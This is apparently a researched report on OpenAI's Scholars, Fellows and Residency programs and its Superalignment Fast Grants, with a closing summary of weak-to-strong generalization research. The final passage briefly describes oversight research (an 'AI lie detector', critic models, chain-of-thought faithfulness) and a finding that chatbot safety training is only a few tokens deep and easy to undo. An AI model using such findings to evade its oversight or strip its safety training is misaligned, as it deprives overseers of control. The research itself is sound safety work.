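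Eloundou described the project as a way of steering behavior and wanted to show that it was practical and simple. Someone who cared about safety could use it to steer a model towards its most careful teacher. Going by her stated aim, the project belongs under "everything else", unless OpenAI meant its label to apply to her.

In *Scaling Laws for Language Transfer Learning*, Kim, also in the 2021 cohort, studied how much first training a model on English helps it learn another language, and how the benefit changes with the size of the model and the amount of data. *Road so far* (2021) describes a project on test-time compute, the computing power a model uses when it answers rather than when it learns. In the project, a model had to find its way through a network built from data on almost 30,000 American cities and towns. Other Scholars that year studied ways of dividing text into pieces for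 a model to read. Work on contrastive learning, in which a model learns by telling matching and non-matching examples apart, included a study of how such models fail.

### Did safety-related work become more common?

The share of safety-related projects, direct and adjacent combined, rose from one in eight in 2019 to three in seven in 2020, then fell to two in nine in 2021. These numbers are too small to support any firm conclusion, because a single Scholar with a different interest could have changed the pattern. If the six safety-related projects had fallen at random among the 24 Scholars, a cohort of seven would have had three or more about one time in five.

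The share of safety-related projects also depends on how they are sorted. Counting both doubtful 2021 projects would bring that year's total to three of nine, or four if OpenAI's "AI safety" label belonged to someone else. The share would then be higher after 2019 and roughly level from 2020 to 2021. Counting only direct safety work would leave one project each in 2020 and 2021 and none in 2019. Under any of these rules, most Scholars worked on topics other than safety.

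The mentors' interests explain the Scholars' methods better than they explain the Scholars' interest in safety. OpenAI named the mentors of all seven 2020 Scholars. Cobbe, who had helped create CoinRun, mentored the CoinRun project. Jerry Tworek worked on reinforcement learning for robots, and his Scholar, Cathy Yeh, also chose reinforcement learning, as she wrote in her *OpenAI Scholars intro*. Her final project was about credit assignment, the problem of working out which earlier action led to a much later reward. However, OpenAI may have matched mentors to interests that the Scholars had already stated.

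None of the three mentors on the safety-related projects in 2020 was known mainly for safety research. Mishkin's mentor, Alec Radford, was a leading author of GPT-2, and Power's was McLeavey. Mishkin's concern with hazards was her own, and Radford's expertise probably helped her attack the model. According to OpenAI, Geoffrey Irving, who did work on safety there, mentored Dolapo Martins in 2018, but Martins's project is among the unsorted ones. OpenAI thanked its "community mentors" for 2019 but did not name them on the projects page, so mentors cannot be compared across all years.

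Natasha Jaques mentored two Scholars on very different projects. In 2018 she mentored Rhodes, who had chosen to generate new writing about songs. When Rhodes announced the plan in *OpenAI Scholar, Week 1* (2018), she had already collected about 10,000 songs from a music website. According to her project plan, *OpenAI Scholar* (2018), Jaques helped her design the network and debug, and put her in touch with Jesse Engel, who helped develop the method she was using. In 2020 Jaques worked with Kamal Ndousse on agents that learn by watching more skilled agents in the same environment.

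OpenAI's research seems a better explanation for the safety-related topics. All three of the 2020 projects studied either GPT-2 or CoinRun, both built by the company. The 2021 project on human feedback followed the company's study of summarization. A newcomer with a few months and a mentor at OpenAI would naturally pick a model or game that people there knew well. As OpenAI's language models got better at writing, they got better at writing hateful or false things, which gave Scholars more safety problems to study.

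Fellows had less freedom than Scholars to choose a subject that no team at OpenAI was working on, because they worked inside a research team. The example topics in the call by Schiavo and colleagues were all general research. In the first cohort of Fellows, Sam McCandlish found that the trade-off between how much experience a system needs and how long it takes to train is predictable, which helps researchers decide how much computing power to use. Hall reported that all six Fellows in that cohort had written or contributed to papers.

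## The Residency: a paid job for people from other fields

The Residency replaced the Scholars and Fellows programs in April 2022, when its first cohort began. In the founding announcement, OpenAI presented it as a path to a permanent job for researchers and engineers who were not yet working on AI. OpenAI would pay residents to do work it needed, rather than to study as the Scholars had.

### Learning on the job

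Residents went straight to work on live projects, without the two-month curriculum that Fellows had. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist, said the aim was to teach the most important practical skills "as quickly as possible". OpenAI does not seem to have published a comparison of the two methods, so it is hard to tell whether residents learned faster than Fellows.

Jacqueline Hehir, the program's manager, described how the Residency works in her OpenAI information session in August 2024. She matches each resident with a team. For the first 60 to 90 days, the resident and a mentor work closely together, beginning with a starter project. The resident then gets a larger project that the team considers important, and the mentor acts more like a coach. Residents give one presentation halfway through and another at the end. Between 10 and 20 residents are at the company at any time, and they don't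 compete with each other for permanent jobs.

Hart Andrin, a mathematician who had worked for hedge funds before becoming a resident in 2023, gave *Let's Verify Step by Step*, an OpenAI paper on getting language models to solve math problems, as an example of the kind of project a resident might do. The model writes out a solution in steps, and researchers train a second model to judge whether each step is correct. The first model then writes many solutions to a new problem, and the researchers choose the one the second model rates highest. A resident on such a project would collect the data, train the judging model and work out what to change when the results were poor.

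Andrin had not worked on that paper, but chose it because OpenAI had published it and he could not discuss his own project in detail. Such confidentiality makes residents' work much harder to study than that of Scholars, who had to publish their code and blog about their progress. Some residents have published research, but outsiders could not sort all their projects by subject.

Applicants now studied the old curriculum on their own. When a listener asked how to prepare for the Residency, Andrin recommended writing code over reading theory and named *Spinning Up in Deep RL*, though he wasn't sure it was still up to date. OpenAI had paid the 2019 Scholars and Fellows to work through that course. It later made self-study in machine learning a preferred qualification for residents, so newcomers did some of that learning without pay.

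### Who could apply

Unlike Scholars, the Residency was open to everyone, though OpenAI promised to "make a special effort to hear from underrepresented groups in technology". It did not explain what the effort would involve, and it does not seem to have published figures on the residents that would show whether the effort worked.

OpenAI helped residents with immigration and moving costs, whereas Scholars had needed permission to work in the United States before they applied. Andrin, a Canadian, got his visa this way and said the process was smooth. By 2024 OpenAI would pay for several kinds of work visa, but it would not begin an application for permanent residence until a resident had a permanent job. Scholars could study from home, but residents had to live near San Francisco and come to the office three days a week, an obstacle OpenAI had tried to remove for people with families in 2018.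 Residents also had to take leave from any university post, and students could not stay enrolled.

The founding announcement described two tracks. The software engineering track was for experienced engineers who wanted an engineering job at an AI company. The research track was for people with achievements in a science such as physics or neuroscience who wanted to become AI researchers. OpenAI later merged the two. By October 2024, OpenAI's *Residency 2025* described a program mainly for researchers that also welcomed software engineers who wanted to move into research.

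The Residency had no formal education requirement, but the interviews were demanding. Hehir said residents had to be as strong technically as permanent staff, though in different subjects. OpenAI tested applicants' programming and mathematics instead of using its interviews for permanent researchers, which would have favored people who already knew machine learning. Hehir had hired professional poker players, who turned out to be good at statistics. She advised people whose main research was already in AI to apply for an ordinary job.

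Applicants also had to be quick. OpenAI posted the 2025 Residency on 15 October 2024 and planned to accept applications for only ten days. It had dropped fixed cohorts by then because its research teams wanted to hire whenever they had room. Hehir wanted people who could start within about 60 to 100 days of a posting.

### Pay

In July 2025 Fortune reported an annual rate of $210,000, which comes to about $105,000 for six months. Hehir had given the same figure in her session, which Fortune drew on for much of its article, so it probably took the number from her. By comparison, the last Scholars received $60,000 for six months.

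In the posting for the 2026 Residency, OpenAI offered $18,300 a month, or $109,800 for the six months. The monthly rate was about 5% higher than the earlier one. Eligible residents could earn a bonus on top of their equity.

Fortune called residents talent at "cut-rate prices", comparing their pay with what AI companies were offering established researchers in 2025, when Meta was reportedly tempting OpenAI's staff with signing bonuses of more than $100 million. Few people received such offers, and residents would not have been among them. But the residency does let OpenAI observe someone for six months at a modest cost before deciding whether to keep them.

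### From a path into AI to a "talent discovery engine"

OpenAI described the program differently each time it advertised it.

| | Founding announcement | Posting for 2025 | Posting for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | A path to a full-time job at OpenAI | A path into AI for people from other fields | Finding people who could become leaders in AI research |
| People sought | Software engineers, and researchers from sciences outside machine learning | Mainly researchers in fields such as mathematics, physics and neuroscience | Inventors, startup founders, contest winners and self-taught engineers, as well as researchers from nearby fields |
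| Job afterwards | The purpose of the program | Residents had to be available for one | Some residents might be considered for one |
| Diversity | Special effort to reach underrepresented groups | Unconventional education welcome | Unconventional backgrounds welcome |

In 2024 OpenAI still aimed the Residency at people changing careers, ideally specialists in another science who needed a way into AI, and expected them to grow into full-time contributors over the six months. In its 2026 posting, it said it wanted to build a "talent discovery engine" and find people who stood out for their originality and how fast they learned. It expected them to "ramp quickly" and contribute during the program, and it made permanent jobs depend on the company's needs as well as on a resident's performance.

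The description of the applicants changed too. The 2022 terms were for people who did not yet focus on AI, but founders with working AI products were near the top of the list for 2026. Hehir had hinted at a reason in 2024. Undergraduates were by then running their own models on hardware they had bought, and she thought the Residency would have to evolve as more people gained access to AI. With so many talented people already experimenting with AI, OpenAI had less need to persuade physicists to try it.

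The program probably changed less than the new wording suggests. Hehir already said in 2024 that she had no "archetype" of a great resident, and the 2026 posting uses the same word to make the same point. Her poker players would have fitted the 2026 description better than the one OpenAI published two months after she spoke. In the 2026 posting, OpenAI still welcomed mathematicians and neuroscientists and still promised mentoring.

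The job posting shows only whom OpenAI wanted to attract, and too few residents are known by name to show whom it chose. One former resident quoted on OpenAI's page about the program, Tyna Eloundou, was not new to the field, as she had already been a Scholar in 2021.

OpenAI mentioned underrepresented groups less over the same period. On the Residency page, online in August 2025, it still encouraged "diverse applicants to reflect the human experience in our work". In the two postings, it wrote only about education and career, apart from the usual equal-opportunity notice. After 2022, OpenAI had no entry program with diversity as its main purpose.

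### How far the Residency was about safety

In the founding announcement and the 2025 and 2026 postings, OpenAI did not name any harm or misbehaviour that residents should help prevent. In the announcement, Sutskever credited Scholars and Fellows with advancing the goal of "beneficial AGI", and Sam Altman invited people to help "invent the future". Both statements are too vague to establish safety as the program's purpose. OpenAI wrote as much about safety in its postings after its safety leaders left in 2024 as it had before.

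In November 2026 Anthropic, a rival company, opened a similar program with a safety purpose. The residency lasted between six weeks and six months and was for professors, founders and senior engineers from other technical fields, with no background in machine learning required. Anthropic wanted people who would move into full-time work on "making AI systems safe and beneficial", and the mentors it listed included the leaders of three alignment teams. Its phrase is also broad, but it describes the work that residents should go on to do, whereas OpenAI invited people to do AI research in general.

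OpenAI also did not select residents for an interest in safety. It asked for programming, mathematics and evidence of achievement. The closest it came to asking about values was a preference for people motivated "to discover AI breakthroughs and their potential benefits to humanity", a description that fits someone who wants to build more capable systems at least as well as someone worried about them. Hehir said some interviews covered OpenAI's mission, so a candidate could have raised safety there.

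An interest in safety might matter more once OpenAI had decided to interview someone. Hehir asked candidates what excited them so that she could look for a team with matching interests. Some were "really passionate about safety", she said, while others loved designing systems. But the team also needed room for a resident, and it couldn't tell candidates about much of its work, even if they had signed a non-disclosure agreement. Andrin said he could not have chosen a team before joining because he didn't know what any of them did. A physicist who cared about safety could therefore ask for a safety team but had to rely on Hehir to find one.

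A resident's work depended heavily on the placement. One posting was for the Model Behavior team, which decided how OpenAI's models behaved. OpenAI wrote that it used alignment methods to make them "reflect fundamental values and improve creative intelligence". The methods were reinforcement learning from human feedback and reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model judges the answers instead of a person. Using a model is cheaper but passes on any faults in the judging model.

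The resident's tasks had more to do with the product than with safety. They included designing hard tests of creative intelligence, generating training data, adding behaviors to the models behind ChatGPT, and helping designers and engineers turn prototypes into features. OpenAI wanted applicants familiar with machine learning, large language models and product development, and did not mention harm or misuse. The work is adjacent to safety, as is Jonathan Ward's study of reward modelling, because a resident would have learned methods that safety researchers use every day.

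OpenAI's stated aims for the post were values and creativity, and the tasks it listed were mostly about creativity. The whole job could be called alignment under a broad definition, in which an aligned model is one that behaves as people intend. A user might well be safer with a model that reflects good values, but under that definition almost any improvement to ChatGPT would count as safety work.

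At least one resident had work with a stated safety aim. Akshay Jagadeesh, a neuroscientist with a doctorate from Stanford, joined OpenAI as a research resident after almost three years at Harvard Medical School. Connected to India, a news site, reported that his work would contribute to safer AI systems and to the use of AI in health and medicine. The article describes his plans when he joined, so it doesn't show how he divided his time between them. There may be many others like him, since OpenAI was hiring about 30 residents a year and does not seem to have published a list of their teams.

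### Whether the program is open in late 2026

OpenAI does not appear to be accepting applications for the Residency. It posted the most recent known round on 2 December 2025 with a removal date of 6 January 2026, and the posting was gone from one job site by that evening. The round offered six months in San Francisco at $18,300 a month, with a flexible start date and no promise of a job afterwards.

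The Residency was not among the 781 open jobs that OpenAI listed in early September 2026. The list did include a dozen posts for researchers on its alignment and safety teams, so the company was recruiting for safety directly. The Residency's absence in September proves little, because Hehir had said that it usually opened in March and October. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026), a guide for people outside the usual hiring routes, provides somewhat better evidence. Its list of coming deadlines, updated on 4 November, includes Anthropic's residency but not OpenAI's.

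OpenAI could still reopen the program at short notice. In *AI Researcher residency at OpenAI*, a thread on the company's developer forum, one user quoted OpenAI's policy of opening places on a rolling basis as the business needed them. Others asked about autumn 2025 but got no answer before a moderator closed the thread and sent them to the careers page. The next posting came in December 2025.

Meanwhile, OpenAI has created another way in for beginners. In March 2026, when Hehir would normally have advertised the Residency, the company posted *Research Scientist / Research Engineer* (2026), a call for an "early career cohort" to start on 3 June. It was mainly for undergraduates and recent graduates who had done well in contests such as the International Mathematical Olympiad. They would be permanent employees from the start, earning $295,000 a year, and would spend a month in a research bootcamp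 before choosing a team. The bootcamp brought back some of the structured teaching that OpenAI had abandoned in 2022.

The new cohort competes with the Residency for some of the same people, since OpenAI also named Olympiad contestants in the 2026 Residency posting. A young mathematician who could get into either would have little reason to choose the Residency, which lasts six months, pays less and doesn't guarantee a job. The cohort is a poorer fit for the people the Residency was created for, such as a neuroscientist ten years into a career. OpenAI did not make safety a purpose or a criterion of the cohort either.

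## Hiring figures and later careers

The last of the four tests of safety focus is where participants went afterwards. OpenAI has published figures on how many of them it hired, but none on how many went into safety work. The later careers of 13 Scholars, Fellows and residents are partial evidence. Two worked on alignment, four on closely related subjects, and six did other things, while one is hard to place.

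### One in six technical staff

When OpenAI announced the Residency, it said it had made more than 20 full-time hires through its "mentorship programs" in the previous three years, and that they made up one in six of its technical staff. That implies a technical staff of about 120 to 150, if "more than 20" meant 20 to 25.

OpenAI did not say which programs it was counting. They must have included Scholars and Fellows, and may have included interns. OpenAI also did not say whether the total included people who had since left, such as Sam McCandlish, a 2018 Fellow who was by then at Anthropic, which he co-founded. If the total included such people, the programs' share of OpenAI's current staff was lower than one in six.

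A bigger gap is the total number of participants. The four Scholars cohorts and the first two Fellows cohorts had 44 places, two of which went to Christine McLeavey, so 43 people took part. If OpenAI hired 21 of them, it hired about half. The real rate was probably lower, because OpenAI was also recruiting Fellows to start in July 2019 and does not seem to have said how many it took.

OpenAI was much more likely to hire Fellows than Scholars. In May 2019 it announced that all six of the fall 2018 Fellows were joining its technical staff. Hall wrote only that the company was hiring "a number" of the six before them. If that meant at least two, the first 12 Fellows produced eight or more hires. If the total was 21 and all the other hires were Scholars, OpenAI hired at most 13 of the 32 Scholars, or about 40%, compared with at least two-thirds of the Fellows. OpenAI had chosen the two groups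 differently, since its call for the February 2019 Fellows gave priority to people who could stay on full-time.

OpenAI also left out how many participants it offered jobs to and how many of the people it hired went into safety. Its announcement therefore doesn't show whether the hires were product engineers or alignment researchers.

### Job offers to residents

The most quoted claim about hiring from the Residency is Fortune's 2025 report that "nearly every resident who performs well" receives a full-time offer. Fortune did not report how many residents perform well, so the claim does not show what share of all residents receive offers.

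The phrase is also close to circular. In OpenAI's recorded talk *Alternative Paths to Becoming a Research Scientist* (2024), former resident Brydon Eastman explained that each resident has a mentor and a manager, and that the manager decides on the offer. The same person therefore judges whether a resident has performed well and decides whether to hire them. Fortune's sentence would be true if 15 of 30 residents met the standard and 14 got offers, and also if 29 met it and 28 got offers.

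Eastman put the "survival rate" of his cohort at about 50%. He thought success depended on how quickly people got things done. Some residents, especially those from universities, tried to find the most mathematically perfect idea before they had any results, while the successful ones tried something rough and learned from its failure. According to Eastman, OpenAI told residents plainly what level they had to reach by the end of the six months, and cared more about whether they reached it than about any particular project.

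Hehir, the Residency's manager, gave a more positive account three months later. She said in OpenAI's information session that the conversion rate was "really high" but not 100%, which the company did not aim for because it was taking "calculated risks" on people. Every resident with an offer had accepted it, which shows how much residents wanted to stay but not how many received offers.

Both accounts may be right. Eastman joined when residents still started together in cohorts, and OpenAI may have since become better at choosing them. Hehir gave no number, so "really high" could mean 70% or 95%. Eastman's 50% is a loose recollection of one small group, but he was speaking at a company event and had no obvious reason to understate the odds.

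### Where named alumni went

The table below sorts 13 careers much as the projects were sorted, so a job that relies heavily on learning from human feedback counts as adjacent. It lists work each person did after the program, which may not be their current job.

| Name | Program | Later work | Sorted as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jonathan Ward | Scholar and Fellow | OpenAI's Alignment team | Safety |
| Kamal Ndousse | Scholar, 2020 | Alignment research at Anthropic | Safety |
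| Pamela Mishkin | Scholar, 2020 | Human feedback and social effects of AI at OpenAI | Adjacent |
| Kata Slama | Scholar, 2020 | Human feedback at OpenAI | Adjacent |
| Christina Kim | Scholar, 2021 | Applied engineering, then post-training at OpenAI | Adjacent |
| Brydon Eastman | Resident | Post-training at OpenAI | Adjacent |
| Sam McCandlish | Fellow, 2018 | Co-founder of Anthropic | Doubtful |
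| Karl Cobbe | Fellow, 2018 | Mathematical reasoning in language models at OpenAI | Other |
| Josh Meier | Fellow, 2018 | Language models of proteins at Facebook | Other |
| Christine McLeavey | Scholar and Fellow, 2018 | Manager of OpenAI's Multimodal team | Other |
| Nadja Rhodes | Scholar, 2018 | Heading for machine learning engineering | Other |
| Tyna Eloundou | Scholar, 2021 | OpenAI's technical staff | Other |
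| Hart Andrin | Resident, 2023 | OpenAI's Frontiers research team | Other |

Ward is the clearest case of a project leading directly to a job. He studied reward modelling in the program, and OpenAI announced that he would return in 2022 as a full-time researcher on the Alignment team.

Few others moved so directly from their project to their later work. Ndousse had worked as a Scholar on agents that learn by watching more skilled agents, which had no stated connection to safety. He later moved to Anthropic and helped write its 2022 paper on using human feedback to train a helpful and harmless assistant. Slama had tried to predict epileptic seizures as a Scholar. She and Mishkin both helped write OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that the company trained with human feedback to follow instructions. Of these three, only Mishkin had shown an interest in safety in her project.

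This report classes Mishkin's and Slama's work on InstructGPT as adjacent for the same reason as Ward's project. OpenAI presented InstructGPT as alignment research, but it was also a better product, and OpenAI soon made it the default model for paying customers. A broader count would put both women in the safety group and double its size.

Kim had worked as a software engineer at startups, and some of her roommates were OpenAI researchers who had just published GPT-2. They suggested she build a startup around language models, but she became more interested in AGI and began studying on her own. When the Residency opened, she was a software engineer on OpenAI's AppliedAI team. By 2024 she worked in post-training, which turns a model that has already learned from a huge collection of text into something people can use. She has contributed to ChatGPT, GPT-4 and WebGPT, a model that looks things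 up on the web. In OpenAI's talk, she called post-training the last research team to handle a model before it might become a product. Eastman, a former cancer modeller, worked on the same team.

McCandlish's career is hard to classify because people disagree about Anthropic, which he co-founded. The company says it exists to make AI safe and has to build the most advanced models to study their dangers. Someone who accepts this argument could consider his the most important safety career to come out of any of the programs. A critic who thinks Anthropic speeds up a dangerous race would reach the opposite conclusion. McCandlish himself worked on training large models, including how much data and computing power they need, which was already the subject of his Fellows project.

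The other six careers have little to do with safety. McLeavey managed the team working on systems that handle images and sound as well as text. Cobbe co-wrote *Let's Verify Step by Step*, the paper on mathematical reasoning that Andrin later chose as an example of a resident's work. Eloundou joined OpenAI's technical staff, according to her website. In 2023 she and Mishkin co-wrote a study of how language models might affect American jobs, which is a possible harm of AI, but one caused by systems that work as intended.

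Safety and adjacent work account for six of these 13 careers, compared with six of the 31 projects that could be sorted by subject. Part of the increase is probably real. After 2021 OpenAI put much more effort into human feedback, so anyone who stayed was more likely to work with it. But the two groups are not comparable, because the list of careers includes two residents, whose projects were confidential, and favors people who publish papers or speak at company events.

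### What participants said they gained

Scholars, Fellows and residents mostly say they benefited from being around experienced researchers. McLeavey called her time in the programs "my foot in the door" and said her mentors had a huge influence on MuseNet. Ward said that a mentor, OpenAI's computing infrastructure and the people around him had helped him develop "research taste", a sense of which questions are worth pursuing. Both statements come from OpenAI's announcement, written to attract applicants.

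Blog posts from the time are less polished but similar. Slama (2020), in *OpenAI blog1*, described her first days as a whirlwind of studying, coding and educational "water cooler conversation", and compared how much she was learning to how much a small child learns. Helen Ji, a 2019 Scholar, looked forward to learning from OpenAI's researchers and Fellows as well as from the other Scholars. She was also considering projects on fairness and on detecting toxic comments, because existing software misclassified friendly swearing as abuse. Her final project was on sentiment, a related subject with a weaker connection to harm.

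Scholars who worked from home had less of this contact. In *Advice on OpenAI Scholars*, Rhodes listed her mentor, the computing credits, the time to learn and the publicity among the program's benefits. She was based outside San Francisco but visited OpenAI a couple of times to meet people. Some of her regrets were about mistakes that a colleague working nearby might have caught early. For example, she had not set aside any data for testing, and by the time she needed some for her final project, it was too late to collect more.

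Kim found working on her own research project as a Scholar somewhat isolating, though she liked having a group of people with the same struggles. She considered the Residency a much better program because residents join a team. Eastman compared it to "grad school if grad school was supportive". He found it useful that his mentor had no say in the job offer, because he could ask naive questions and get an honest opinion of his chances. But residents were under pressure, as deadlines moved forward without warning and a promising project could suddenly lose its purpose when someone elsewhere in the company found a better method.

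These people talked about learning to code, choosing problems and working fast, which are useful skills on any research team, including an alignment team. None of them said the programs had made them interested in safety.

### A recruitment route or a contribution to the field

The programs might have served mainly to recruit for OpenAI, or might have added people to AI research as a whole. The case for recruitment is strongest for Fellows and residents. OpenAI asked both groups to be available for a job afterwards. It hired at least eight of the first 12 Fellows, and no resident has turned down an offer. OpenAI's careers page *Emerging Talent* lists residencies alongside internships and entry-level jobs.

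Alumni also helped OpenAI train later newcomers. Three of the seven mentors for the 2020 Scholars, McLeavey, Cobbe and Johannes Otterbach, were former Fellows, according to OpenAI's list of that year's projects. By 2024, according to Hehir, some former residents were managers and many had become mentors. Kim, a former Scholar, had recently mentored a resident who then got a permanent job. OpenAI was growing quickly and needed mentors, and its alumni knew what it was like to start without a background in machine learning.

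The Scholars program contributed more to the wider field. Participants had to publish their code, and most probably did not go on to work at OpenAI. When the first cohort finished, OpenAI wrote that all eight were "going on to work or teach within machine learning", a statement of their plans at the time. Synced similarly described Rhodes as on her way to becoming a machine learning engineer.

OpenAI helped pay for the training of people who later benefited other organisations. McCandlish and Ndousse moved to Anthropic, a competitor, and Meier applied language models to biology. For the field of AI safety, it may not matter much which company employs a good alignment researcher, but OpenAI is unlikely to have designed a recruitment program to produce this result.

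Both interpretations are based on the people who are easiest to find. Someone who went back to an old job after three months as a Scholar had little reason to write about it, and OpenAI had no reason to quote them. Eastman's cohort lost about half its members, but none of them seems to have published an account of it. We therefore cannot use the six careers with some connection to safety to estimate what share of all participants had such careers.

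It is even harder to know what the alumni would have done without the programs. The first Scholars won their places against strong competition, so several would probably have got into AI without OpenAI's help. Kim was already studying machine learning and lived with people who worked at OpenAI. The program is more likely to have helped Rhodes, since other companies' residencies had turned her down. Only OpenAI knows which applicants narrowly missed a place and would make a fair comparison.

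Andrin is one of the few alumni who have answered this question directly. He told Hehir that without the Residency he would probably have stayed in finance or returned to academic mathematics. Asked the same question given what he knows now, he said he would still want to work on AI, perhaps in education or health care, or on policies to make sure people can use it safely and fairly.

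## The superalignment grants and the graduate fellowship

On 14 December 2023 OpenAI launched the $10 million Superalignment Fast Grants, which included the Superalignment Fellowship for graduate students. Applicants had to propose safety research, whereas Scholars, Fellows and residents had worked on it only if their own interests or their team led them to it. OpenAI published detailed terms for the grants but does not appear to have published a list of winners, the number of applications or any evaluation.

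### Where the money came from

Five days before the launch, Burns (2023) told researchers that OpenAI would give $7 million in grants, plus more than $2 million in prizes over the following year for the best work building on a paper by its superalignment team. The talk and the paper are both titled *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. According to a note on the talk's transcript, OpenAI then dropped the prizes and moved the money into the Fast Grants.

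The change probably helped students. Someone competing for a prize has to pay for computing power first and may never get the money back, whereas a grant arrives before the work starts. But OpenAI would presumably have announced the winners of a prize, so outsiders would now know who they were.

OpenAI wrote that it was launching the program "in partnership with Eric Schmidt" but did not say how much he paid. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on the program at OpenAI, thanked Schmidt for his support but didn't give a figure either. The only estimate of the split comes from a comment under a post by Yadav on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site popular with people who work on AI safety. The commenter wrote that at least half of the money came from Schmidt Futures, one of Schmidt's philanthropic organisations, and that OpenAI handled publicity and administration.

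The commenter gave no source, so the claim is weak evidence, though nothing OpenAI wrote contradicts it. If it is right, OpenAI spent at most $5 million of its own money, which would pay about 45 residents for six months at the 2026 rate.

### What applicants were offered

Academic labs, nonprofits and individual researchers could apply for grants of $100,000 to $2 million. Graduate students could apply for the $150,000 fellowship, or for one of these grants if they needed more computing power.

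The fellowship's $75,000 stipend came to $6,250 a month, less than the $10,000 a month that OpenAI had paid its last Scholars. But the Scholars had left jobs to study full-time for six months, while a graduate student could stay in a degree program and keep a supervisor. The other $75,000, for research, was three times the $25,000 in computing credits that each of the first Scholars received.

OpenAI set a deadline of 18 February 2024, a little over nine weeks after the launch, and promised a decision within four weeks, by 17 March. Academic funders often take several months, and a student who wants to start a project in the summer may not be able to wait that long. OpenAI advised applicants to keep the main application short, link to anything longer, and say concretely what they planned to do. A researcher could take part in several applications as long as they mentioned the others.

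OpenAI expected many applications, and a four-week review left it little time to ask outside experts about each one or to help a promising newcomer improve a poor proposal. A quick process favors people who can already describe a good alignment project in a page or two.

That is an awkward fit with the people OpenAI hoped to attract. It wrote that it was "actively looking" for researchers who wanted to work on alignment for the first time. But the winners got much less guidance than the Scholars, who had at least an hour a week with a mentor. OpenAI planned to invite the winners to a Slack group with its own researchers and others in the field, and to hold office hours where they could discuss their work with its staff. A student whose supervisor knew nothing about alignment would have depended heavily on this support.

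OpenAI described the fellowship as lasting one year "in the first instance" and hoped to continue it if it went well.

### Weak supervisors and strong models

OpenAI's first research direction was weak-to-strong generalization, in which a less capable supervisor trains a more capable model. The company's own researchers had just started working on it. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) introduced the idea, and OpenAI announced the paper on the same day as the grants. At least five of its 12 authors also contributed to the grant announcement, including the superalignment team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike.

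Nobody could run experiments on supervising superhuman models in 2023, because no such models existed. According to Burns, most alignment researchers had therefore either analysed future problems in theory, without experiments to correct them, or experimented on current models and missed problems that only later models would have. His team wanted an experiment that researchers could run immediately and that resembled the future problem in at least one important way, so they used a small model in place of the human supervisor and a large model in place of the superhuman system.

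The researchers first train a small model, about as capable as GPT-2, on a task with the correct answers. On a typical language task, it gets a little over 60% right. They then train GPT-4 on the same task with the correct answers to estimate the best it can do. Finally, they train a fresh copy of GPT-4 on the small model's answers, including the wrong ones.

Burns said he had not known what to expect. GPT-4 might learn to imitate the small model, including its mistakes, since that is what the training rewards. Or it might do much better, because it had already learned a lot from its earlier training, and the small model's answers might be enough to indicate which of its abilities to use.

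The result fell in between. GPT-4 did clearly better than its supervisor and clearly worse than it did with correct answers. One way to measure this is the share of the gap that the strong model closes:

share closed = (strong model's score − supervisor's score) ÷ (best possible score − supervisor's score)

A share of zero means pure imitation, and a share of one means the poor supervision did no harm. In a hypothetical case where the supervisor scores 60% and GPT-4 could reach 90%, a score of 80% closes two-thirds of the gap.

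Burns's team repeated the experiment on 22 language tasks with models of many sizes, and usually found the same pattern. They also tried a small change to the training that rewards the strong model for confident predictions, which makes it easier for the model to disagree with its supervisor. This helped on about three-quarters of the tasks. When the gap between the two models was largest, supervisors with about 60% accuracy could produce strong models with over 80%. OpenAI described the result in *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023) as close to GPT-3.5's level, even on hard problems the small model had got wrong.

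The method's most serious weakness is that it worked less well for reward modelling, which Jonathan Ward had studied as a Scholar. Reward modelling was the task that mattered most for aligning chatbots, and Burns said that getting good results on it was still an open problem.

Members of his audience raised two others. One asked how anyone would know that the strong model had generalized in the way its supervisors intended. In the experiment, the researchers had the correct answers and could check the model against them, but people supervising a superhuman model would not have them. Burns suggested testing whether the supervision left room for several very different ways of generalizing, and distrusting the result if it did. He described this as mostly future work.

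Another asked whether it might be better to ignore the weak supervisor. Burns agreed that simply asking GPT-4 to do the task, without further training, worked about as well. This did not hold for smaller models, and he expected it not to hold for future ones, but he did not have time to explain why. That leaves a gap in the argument, because the largest models were supposed to be the best guide to the future.

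Burns also pointed out that the comparison with people is imperfect. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what a person would say, including the person's mistakes. GPT-4 had not learned to predict GPT-2 in this way, so the experiment may make the problem look easier than it will be.

EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, has since repeated part of the work with two of them, Qwen1.5 0.5B and the much larger Llama 3 8B. It found weak-to-strong generalization on all 21 of its language datasets. It then tried several ways of improving the training, but nearly all of them failed. Only a version of the confidence method from OpenAI's paper showed what EleutherAI called "possible" signs of helping consistently.

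Burns had told his audience that the subject was full of "low-hanging fruit" and that they could do much better than his team. EleutherAI's results support the basic finding but not his optimism. Both of EleutherAI's models were far smaller than GPT-4, so some of the failed methods might still work with larger models.

The subject was practical for a program aimed at newcomers. Burns said it needed little computing power or preparation and was closer to ordinary machine learning than any other direction in alignment he knew of. People with expertise in a neighbouring subject, such as robustness, could use the methods they already had. A student with $75,000 for research could reasonably expect to produce a result within a year.

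### Lie detectors, critics and shallow safety training

OpenAI named interpretability as its second direction and gave the example of an "AI lie detector". If a model's output described a program as safe, and the program was too long for the user to read, a researcher who understood the model's internal signals might be able to check whether the output matched what the model had represented internally. This would not require a human judge as capable as the model, but it would require far more knowledge of models' internal workings than anyone had in 2023.

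The third direction was scalable oversight, which means using AI systems to help people judge other AI systems' work on tasks too complex for people to judge alone. OpenAI researchers published an example in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), a paper on language models that look for errors in code written by other models. They thanked Leike and Sutskever for "their vision of superalignment". Deciding whether an error reported by a critic is real is usually easier for a reviewer than finding one, but the critic can still miss bugs.

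The long, open-ended list also included honesty, tests and testbeds, and the faithfulness of chains of thought, meaning whether the reasoning a model writes out is how it reached its answer. Another topic was adversarial robustness, or resistance to deliberate attacks, which Pamela Mishkin had worked on as a Scholar.

One example of research on adversarial robustness from the year of the grants is *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024), a study from Princeton University and Google DeepMind. It appeared in June 2024, less than three months after the date by which OpenAI had promised its grant decisions, so a grant could have paid for at most a small part of it. Qi, Panda and colleagues asked why a chatbot's safety training was so easy to undo, and concluded that the training mostly changed the first few tokens (words or parts of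 words) of a response.

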